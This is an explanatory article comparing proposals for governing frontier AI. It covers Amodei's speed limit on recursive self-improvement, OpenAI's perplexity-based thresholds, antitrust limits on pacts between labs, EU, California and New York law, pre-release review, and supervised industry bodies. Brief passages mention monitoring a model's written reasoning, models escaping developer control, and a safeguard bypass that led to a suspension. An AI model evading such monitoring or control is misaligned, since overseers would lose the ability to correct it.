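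The fourth and newest principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without human involvement. Developers have not reached that point, but AI already does a good deal of the work. METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent August to October inside Anthropic and found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a software developer. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

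Under the speed limit, a company that finished training a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". Congress would write the wait into law, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Researchers could keep using the older model during the wait, and work on safety and security would probably get narrow exceptions. Those exceptions will be hard to define. For example, if the new model finds an error in the company's training software, fixing the error may make the next model both safer and more capable.

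Finally, Amodei wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds and the safeguards a company must have before crossing each one. He names CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Under his proposal, the agency could block the training or deployment of a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if it posed no imminent danger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter by a Goldman Sachs veteran, says these powers together come close to requiring a licence to train. He considers this the most far-reaching idea in the essay and the one that got the least attention.

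In September Amodei had also suggested a cap on the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. The argument is reasonable, but it favours companies that are already good at safety, as Anthropic believes it is. A cap would also be easier for outsiders to check. Inspectors can count chips, but they need tests to judge capabilities, and developers know more than inspectors about how to pass those tests.

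### State laws and lawsuits

Companies that ask Congress for regulation often ask for preemption in return, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Amodei says he wants little preemption. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he wrote that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

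Amodei also wants companies that obey the new law to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. This addresses a common worry that companies could use compliance with safety rules as a defense in court. But he would assign responsibility by fault, as existing law generally does, so the victims of a developer that took reasonable care would recover nothing from it under that rule. This is more favorable to developers than a stricter law, which could make them pay for certain disasters however careful they had been. Amodei doesn't think liability is enough to ensure safety, and wants regulation as well.

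His position on state law looks less settled given a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. In October, Politico reported on a draft, apparently the one whose computation threshold David Sacks attacked, and the full 37 pages surfaced three days later. According to Tech Trenches' summary, the draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only the Commerce Department could have tried to halt a model, and it would have had to show a federal judge in Washington an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Within days, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the language on preemption.

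The power to block in the November essay is much broader. An agency would hold it, and the danger would not have to be imminent. The criticism may have changed Anthropic's mind, or the draft may have been what the company thought Congress could pass. Tech Trenches suspects the private version shows the company's real position. This second-hand account isn't enough to show which explanation is right, but it is easier to hold a company to a bill than to an essay. Amodei has so far offered no bill text and no sponsor in Congress for the speed limit.

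### What Anthropic does without a law

Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following the framework voluntarily. The two differ in strength.

| Matter | Proposed law | Anthropic's own step |
|---|---|---|
| Using a new model to improve the next one | Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen | Wait of 14 days |
| Starting to train a model | Agency can block it until safeguards are good enough | Start moved from November to January at the earliest |
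| Releasing a model | Government can block it | Pause in general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve |
| Embedded evaluators | Compulsory | Anthropic has begun to work with them |
| Deciding when to go ahead | Public agency, within the law | Anthropic |

The 14-day wait applies to any model that "advances the frontier", but safety and security research is exempt. According to Parekh, Amodei presents the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic is using the six-week training delay to better protect its model files and improve alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports that it has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The number of issues may help explain why the company wanted the time, though Amodei insists that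 no security incident caused the delay.

Outsiders can check little of this. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day on which training starts. Anthropic also has not said that anyone checks which research jobs use a new model during the 14 days. There is some evidence for the delay, though, in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. It disclosed that the company had recently chosen to delay a training run "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal liability, so Anthropic probably did delay some training run.

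It is harder to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called the holdups "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and considers six weeks substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, and Parekh puts the early rise at about 8 per cent. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that same day, which obliges many funds to buy. Anthropic also continued to release models this autumn, including updates to its most advanced lines on 9 November.

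A critic might ask why Anthropic waits 14 days if the public needs 60. The developers' own argument is that a company that waits alone loses more than one whose rivals must wait too. That is a fair answer, but it also means we can learn little from the voluntary wait about how Anthropic would behave if a rule required one four to six times as long.

### OpenAI's two principles and its yardstick

In its memo, OpenAI proposes limiting how intelligent a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, becomes relative to humans. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people themselves become more capable. The second principle is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing.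 Developers now do this partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Brockman has warned that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

OpenAI favours setting the thresholds by a measure called perplexity, together with other evaluations. A language model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next in a text. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model assigned to the words that did come next, and a lower score means better predictions.

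Take a sentence that begins "The nurse" and goes on "took his blood pressure". Two invented models give these probabilities to the right word at each step:

| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| took | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| his | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| blood | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| pressure | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All four multiplied | 1/256 | 1/32 |
| Perplexity | 4 | about 2.4 |

Perplexity here is one divided by the fourth root of the product of the probabilities. It's the fourth root because there are four words. Model A's score of 4 means it did as well as if it had been choosing between four equally likely candidates for each word. Model B's score is equivalent to choosing between two and three.

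A regulator could find some use for such a number because it usually falls fairly predictably as developers add computing power and data. A company can therefore estimate it before a training run ends, so a rule could apply in advance. OpenAI calls the number its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

Perplexity is a crude measure of danger, though. A model that gets better at predicting recipes will lower its perplexity without becoming any better at breaking into computers. Later training that teaches a model to carry out long tasks can make it much more dangerous while leaving its perplexity unchanged or even raising it. Using perplexity to measure intelligence "relative to people" is also a problem. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested people at guessing the next word and found them worse than even quite small language models. By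 that measure, machines passed humans years ago, when nobody thought them superintelligent.

OpenAI has decided to publish its models' perplexity over time, although competitors could learn from it. Readers will not be able to verify the figures without the model's internal probabilities, the test text, and proof that the model had not already seen that text in training. Scores from two companies are comparable only if both use the same text and count in the same units. An evaluator with inside access could solve much of this by testing every company's models on the same secret text. The memo doesn't propose that, and it sets no threshold.

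The November memo names no enforcer either. OpenAI writes that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but gives no procedure for doing so. Altman went further in September, when he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI therefore isn't opposed to a law, but the memo would fit a voluntary pact among companies just as well as a statute. Parekh uses the phrase "same direction, very different brakes" to compare it with Amodei's plan.

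OpenAI can also point to a sacrifice of its own. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost" that it has not quantified.

### Agreements between competitors

If the companies all want to slow down, they could agree on a pace among themselves, but American competition law is an obstacle. It forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like one. Good intentions are unlikely to excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the court rejected this because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and judges could not reopen the question industry by industry.

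Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. One form of support would be an antitrust exemption, a law that lets competitors make agreements they otherwise couldn't. But Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting to work with independent auditors, for example. Each company can hire an auditor or publish its safety research without agreeing on anything with its rivals. Joint promises are riskier, and private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged ones. By November, lawyers were publishing advice such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

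Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, has resisted such exceptions on principle. In 2022 she argued in the Wall Street Journal that companies can't save an illegal deal by promising social benefits. The following year she said that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Her reasoning is a strong argument against an exemption for pacing. If a few companies may lawfully meet to decide how fast to improve their models, they can also decide how long customers must wait for better ones, and can set safety standards that newcomers will struggle to meet. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a delay was due to caution or collusion.

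Congress could write a narrower antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements for national defence. Government officials supervise those agreements, and the attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Such conditions remove some of the danger, but the companies would still help set the terms.

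A statute avoids most of the problem. If Congress orders every frontier developer to wait 60 days, the developers haven't made an agreement with each other. They can also lobby for the order together, because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that competition law generally doesn't apply to efforts to persuade the government. Anyone who shares Khan's concern about private pacts therefore has a reason to prefer Amodei's law to an exemption, though they would still want to know who drafted it.

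### Does asking to be bound show good faith?

In the example of the two developers, a company that cared only about money would ask for the law, because the law was worth $6 million to it. A request for regulation is therefore weak evidence of either public spirit or a plot, since the same law also spares the public some accidents. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think an earlier Anthropic proposal for coordinated slowing was genuine. Whatever the company's motive, legislators can look at which terms it picked and whom those terms would hurt.

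Amodei concedes more than a company would need to if it only wanted a comfortable law. An agency could lengthen the wait, set the thresholds and stop Anthropic's own training runs, and its officials might be much stricter than he would like. He would also let states go further and victims sue. But he chose which measures go on the list, and he left out a pause and now the cap on computing power.

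The wording of the speed limit could determine which company benefits from it. Suppose Anthropic finishes a powerful new model two months before a competitor finishes an equally good one. If every model above a fixed capability level must wait 75 days, both companies wait and Anthropic keeps its two-month lead. If only a model that surpasses all existing ones must wait, Anthropic waits and the competitor doesn't, so the competitor can start using its model about two weeks before Anthropic can. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" could mean either. A company that helps Congress define it could gain or lose two and a half months, and neither definition would look self-serving to a casual reader.

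Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of Amodei's diagnosis, including the claim that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to who is making the proposal. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's point holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a leader who sets the pace for everyone has power over his rivals. This supports taking Amodei's evidence seriously but having somebody else write the definitions. Amodei's proposal partly allows for this by letting an agency set the thresholds.

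Many critics instead think the proposals are too weak. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that an earlier Anthropic report was right to warn about self-improving AI but understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them. AI safety experts cited in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) argue that the five principles would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wants to ban superintelligence. Mowshowitz supports most of the list but worries that its tests and audits are too weak, since a company could complete every step and still build something it can't control.

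Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the world would lose or postpone great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. He would combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China, so that slower American development doesn't give China the lead. Altman also says that pacing AI development doesn't mean stopping it.

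Mowshowitz thinks this runs several objections together. Fear of China is a reason not to pause alone, but not a reason to reject a pause that China joined, and he would like Amodei to say whether he would want a joint pause. Amodei's other reasons would still apply in that case. The weightiest is his belief that safe development is possible, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation for it in the essay. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Today Anthropic makes that judgement itself, and its shareholders would lose a great deal of money if it decided to stop. Amodei's own proposal would let a public agency make the decision first.

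## The case for public authorities setting the requirements

Amodei would let a public agency overrule Anthropic, but he picked the agency's powers and the activities it would regulate. People who favour public control instead want a body that answers to the public to write the rules, with companies giving evidence about what their models can do and which controls work.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (the US telecommunications regulator) under President Obama, has made this argument for years. In March he and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, asked "Who is in charge of those in charge?" in *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), published by Brookings, a Washington think tank. They write that a few executives decide what the leading models may do and who can build on them, and that those executives answer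 mainly to their shareholders. Wheeler and Baer blame the privacy and misinformation problems of the social media era on business decisions that harmed other people, so they don't expect better engineering to prevent a repeat. They want an expert federal agency with enforceable rules. Brookings also has a conflict of interest, because Google, Amazon and Meta donate to it, but it is hard to see their influence in a call for a new regulator.

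The argument for public control is that people who could be harmed by AI should have a say in the rules. A hospital that loses its network to someone else's AI agent has no vote on the developer's board, but its staff and patients can elect legislators who will change the rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) quotes Altman's recent remark that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. He may well be right, since every useful technology does some harm, but advocates of public control object to his company deciding how much harm is acceptable.

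Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, makes a similar case in her New York Times article *There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the AI Giants. Use Them.* She wants officials to enforce existing law first, and Congress then to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision, and breaking up companies that control an essential technology along with its inputs and distribution. She accuses Amodei of proposing that AI companies police themselves. That was harsh even as a description of his September essay, and it doesn't fit his November plan at all. But she also objects to policymakers taking guidance from "online manifestoes and blog posts written by tech chief executives", and that objection does apply to his five principles, which he set out in a blog post.

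The Accord drew the same complaint. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote, "Self-regulation? That's a recipe for disaster" (Common Dreams, 2026). In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that the Accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

### Companies as witnesses

Public authorities can set the requirements and still draw on what companies know, but advocates of public control want companies to share it in public. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives briefed senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that neither the press nor the public could assess what the executives claimed, and that the Senate never released a full record. Suppose a developer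 tells senators that outside testing would take a year. At an open hearing, a rival could reply that its own testers need six weeks, which the senators might never learn in a private meeting.

Public authorities can also start from a company's draft. At the G7 summit in June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer, but with governments and civil society joining the companies in writing the standards, and with compliance made compulsory. The commentary cites the Basel Committee, whose standards for bank capital became binding when national regulators enforced them. (It credits the G7 with creating the committee after the 2008 crisis, but central banks founded it in 1974.) The committee is unelected, so its standards get their democratic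 authority from the national governments and regulators that adopt them. A standard that began with Google could gain democratic authority in the same way if those governments were free to change the standard.

Lawfare cites a finding that 80 per cent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if that slows progress. This helps to settle who should make the rules, but not what the rules should require. The main laws so far leave much of that to the companies.

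### The European Union's Act and Code

A single safeguard shows how much a law leaves to the company. Suppose a model has a filter against break-ins, and a rule says the model may succeed in no more than two of a hundred attempts. The developer runs the test and counts five successes.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure Sacks attacked in the American draft bill. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models' files. The details of how to do this are mostly in a separate Code of Practice.

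The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive body), appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on the drafts, and the model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. The experts finished in July 2025, and the Commission and the member states then endorsed the Code as an adequate way to comply with the Act.

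Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. Those that sign can show that they meet the Act by following the Code, while the others have to convince the Commission in some other way and can expect more questions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Code lists cyberattacks among four risks that every signatory to that chapter must assess, so the developer of the filter can't ignore the hazard. But the developer writes its own safety framework, defining levels of risk and the criteria for accepting them, so it would choose the figure of two in a hundred itself. It also designs most of the tests, although the Code usually requires outside evaluators as well. Before release it must send the AI Office a report, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. After counting five break-ins,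 it could improve the filter, hold the model back, or argue that five is acceptable.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to reject that argument. It can demand documents, test the model directly or through experts it appoints, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with sales of $20 billion could owe $600 million. The developers' duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them.

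Critics often say that laws like this arrive out of date, and the AI Act nearly did. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators later had to add the rules on general-purpose models. Even Wheeler (2026) accepts the danger, writing in *Governing the AI Transition* that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". To address this, the EU kept the duties in the Act and put the technical detail in the Code, which experts can revise without a new law. This is quicker, but it moves decisions away from legislators, whose accountability to voters was the reason for preferring a public rule.

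### California and New York

According to CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, originally proposed a state division that would create and enforce standards for AI developers. Industry opposed the bill, legislators removed the division, and the governor vetoed the amended bill. The state's next attempt, SB 53, has developers write the standards instead. It became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

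The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, such as how the company sets thresholds, chooses safeguards and uses outside assessors, but the company decides what to write under each. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Cyberattacks count only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so the law may not cover an attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step.

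Suppose the developer promises in its framework that no more than two in a hundred break-in attempts will succeed. If it releases the model with a rate of five, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual sales takes in that much every 26 minutes. The developer could avoid the penalty by first changing its framework to allow six, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that had only promised to consider its test results carefully could release the same model without violating its framework. The law enforces whatever the company wrote, so companies that make precise promises are the most exposed to penalties.

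Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defend this design. AI changes so fast, they argue, that strict rules might lock in methods that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safeguards and makes them disclose the evidence, which legislators can use to write better rules later. (The report discloses that one of its authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI.)

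SB 53 provides for less verification than the slogan implies. It doesn't require an outside audit or give any inspector the right to enter a company and test a model. The state relies on incident reports, normally due within 15 days, on regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and on employees, whom the law protects if they report a serious danger. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models. Publication still has some value in the meantime. If one company's framework allows ten break-ins and its rival's allows two, journalists and customers can ask the first company why.

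New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have decided that five break-ins in a hundred was unreasonable, even if the company's framework allowed it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the bill, and the final version leaves out that ban.

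Even laws that let developers write their own safety plans can meet fierce opposition. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish such plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill was written by a Republican and had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the senate.

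### Approval before release

Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, wants someone other than the developer to decide whether an AI model is safe to release to the public. In its memo *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) points out that the United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before people can use them. He proposes a mandatory safety review of every frontier model before release. A company could not release a model to the public if it failed the review. The reviewer could be CAISI, which now tests models only by agreement, or a private organisation that the government licenses.

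The developer in the example would still design its filter, but the reviewer would decide whether five break-ins were too many. Sexton doesn't propose a figure. He would also stagger releases, so that people who defend critical infrastructure get a model first. A hospital's security team might use the model to find weaknesses in its own network while the developer was still improving the filter for everyone else.

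| Step | EU Act and Code | California and New York | Third Way's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the hazard | The Code | State law, for catastrophic harm | Reviewer, with advice from intelligence agencies |
| Accepting two break-ins, or five | Developer, but the Commission can object | Developer | Reviewer |
| Designing the filter | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Setting the test | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Developer | Reviewer |
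| Verifying | AI Office and outside evaluators | Incident reports and whistleblowers | Reviewer, before and after release |
| Enforcing | Fines, restriction or withdrawal | Lawsuits with capped penalties | No public release |

If an official can block a release, the official's political superiors can too. Sexton takes this worry seriously, but he argues that the White House already has this power and uses it without clear rules. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its newest models without first carrying out a systematic evaluation. The order came after another company found a way around the safeguards of one of the models, Fable 5, and alerted officials who had played no part in the earlier safety tests. Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable, yet OpenAI faced no such order. Anthropic had fallen out with the Department of War, and he asks whether the administration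 was predisposed to punish it. The administration never explained why it lifted the restrictions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a second improvised intervention over the summer, involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

A law could make such decisions more even-handed. Sexton wants every frontier developer to face the same review. Evaluations would be as open as practicable, and any order to block a model would be time-limited and reversible where possible. A company that thought officials were punishing it could then compare its treatment with a rival's. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president appoints and can dismiss, and a written procedure may not stop a determined president. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, would rely on independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control.

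Khan's own article makes the problem look worse. She describes Congress as distorted by money, the courts as increasingly hostile to economic regulation and the executive branch as corrupt, yet these institutions would have to write, uphold and enforce the rules she wants. In WBOI's interview *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she doubted that the Federal Trade Commission would seriously investigate executives who have private lunches with the president. She wants to repair the institutions and thinks handing their job to the companies would be a mistake. That is a reasonable long-term answer, but it offers little protection from models released in the meantime.

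Speed is the other difficulty. Sexton and Sacks both accept that drug regulators can take years. Suppose a developer brings out a better model every four months. A six-week review would take up about a third of the time that each model is the newest, which is expensive but bearable. With a year-long review, the developer would finish three newer models before the first went on sale. Sexton suggests that reviewers could save time by starting during development, but they would then need access to the company long before the model was ready to sell.

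Advocates of public control disagree about whether AI should need approval in advance. In *Licensing AI is not the answer*, Wheeler (2024) called licences impractical and bad for competition, and preferred a dedicated regulator that writes and enforces standards. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, also look for something between self-regulation and strict approval before release. By contrast, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance and compensation funds can pay the victims of a chemical plant explosion, but no fund could compensate for a catastrophe on the scale that Anthropic describes to its own investors. It therefore calls for licensing, independent testing and a legal power to stop a project in advance.

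Whether a standard backed by a heavy fine is enough depends largely on the harm it is meant to prevent. If a bad filter could lead to a few hundred stolen passwords, the standard is probably enough, and it lets developers release harmless models without waiting. It isn't enough if the same failure could shut down a country's hospitals, because a fine, like a lawsuit, comes too late to protect the patients.

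### Bills in Congress

No federal law now requires any of this. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The most closely watched is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. Under the act, licensed private auditors would check the safety procedures of developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

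An auditor who found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton points out that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before release, whether the public should get the model. The developer with five break-ins in a hundred could therefore release its model unless an auditor judged the danger both imminent and catastrophic, and a filter that fails slightly too often might never meet that standard.

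The bill's sponsors also disagree about state laws. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which covers much of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Three other House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, have published an outline of a separate bill. Senator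 Warner's proposal for a 45-day review has not moved since Ted Cruz blocked it in September.

Every bill that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in a different Congress. In November the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Executives don't face that kind of judgement from voters. The poll doesn't, however, distinguish voters who fear rogue models from those who object to a data centre near their home.

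The majorities are still too small to make law on their own. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Trump has praised self-policing and could veto a mandatory review. Unless he changes his mind or many Republicans turn against him, the states and the EU will probably keep setting the only binding rules written specifically for frontier developers.

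### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would take the decision away from the companies entirely. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations were in place, Common Dreams reports. The developer with the leaky filter might have no new model to release during the pause, depending on how regulators defined "advanced".

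One argument for a ban is that any scheme that judges models one at a time will fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, make this argument and fear that Amodei's plan would let companies carry on as before with official approval. The same criticism applies to Sexton's review, and he partly concedes it when he calls a finding of safety an assessment and not a scientific fact. His answer is to keep models under review after their release. If a model then turns out to be better at break-ins than its testers thought, the developer can withdraw it, but this would not help if people had already downloaded the model or it had escaped the developer's control.

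The lack of an agreed test is also a poor reason to leave the decision with the company. A developer knows its model better than a regulator does, but it can't reliably predict the danger either, and it loses money while it waits. When nobody can tell whether a model is safe, legislators in effect have to decide whether the developer can release it anyway. In California it can, unless its own framework forbids it. Under Sexton's plan the developer would have to wait until a reviewer was satisfied, and if the reviewer mistakenly held back a safe model, the public would go without a useful product for some months.

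A ban would need tests too. Current models already outperform most people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others, so officials would have to decide which abilities count towards surpassing humans, and then measure them. A developer close to the limit would have a strong incentive to report a lower score. The objection about China also applies to a ban in one country. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, which favours compulsory audits, notes that even supporters of a pause think it would need binding commitments from both the United States and China.

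## The case for supervised private bodies

A new federal agency for AI would be as open to political pressure as the existing ones. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, the White House controls every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. He doesn't want to rely on the companies either. He thinks their safety frameworks and review committees are worth building on, but nobody independent checks that the companies follow their own procedures. People who share both worries want an independent private body to write the technical rules and a public authority to supervise it.

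### Stockbrokers, power companies and the Frontier Model Forum

American stockbrokers already work under a supervised self-regulatory organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is an industry body with binding rules that a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve and can change. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) describes how this works and proposes a version for AI.

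A brokerage firm can't trade securities without joining FINRA, so it can't escape a rule by leaving. FINRA drafts the rules. When it proposes a major change, the public can comment and the SEC decides whether to approve it, often within a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Industry fees cover FINRA's $1.3 billion budget. FINRA can inspect, fine, suspend or permanently bar a firm, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

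For AI, Congress would create a new supervising agency and make every developer above a certain size join one industry body. Thomas would build that body out of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work together on safety. By April 2026 every major developer except xAI belonged to it. Membership is voluntary, though, and the Forum has no legal power over its members. Under Thomas's plan it would write binding rules and live on members' fees, while the agency had the final say on rules and penalties. (American courts are wary of laws that hand government power to a private body unless a public agency keeps control.)

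The Forum's technical committees, with some staff on loan from the developers, might have drafted a limit of two successful break-ins per hundred attempts, which the agency then approved. The developer whose model broke into a simulated network in five of a hundred attempts would have to improve its filter and test again. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could fine it and suspend the model. The Forum might be reluctant to punish one of its own members, so Thomas suggests that the agency could also have the power to sue.

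Thomas thinks that binding every rival would remove the penalty for being careful, and that a mandate from Congress would protect the members from antitrust claims. The Forum could also pay market salaries, which a government agency can't.

The idea has had powerful supporters. In July, Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body under the SEC. Anthropic and OpenAI had objected to the government's improvised interventions over the summer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his own version that week, in which the industry would fund the body and a board of independent technical experts would review models. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella praised it. But David Sacks attacked a proposal of this kind in August, and the Accord that the president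 signed in September creates no such body.

In 2024 Christopher Covino proposed a similar arrangement for CEPA, modeled on the regulation of the electricity grid. After blackouts in 2003, Congress let an industry association, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, write and enforce reliability standards for power companies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the standards, and can send back a bad one or ask for new ones. But it can't write its own, whereas the SEC can amend FINRA's rules. Covino also saw the Frontier Model Forum as a possible starting point, though he admitted that the grid's system took decades to develop.

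### A board on the accounting model

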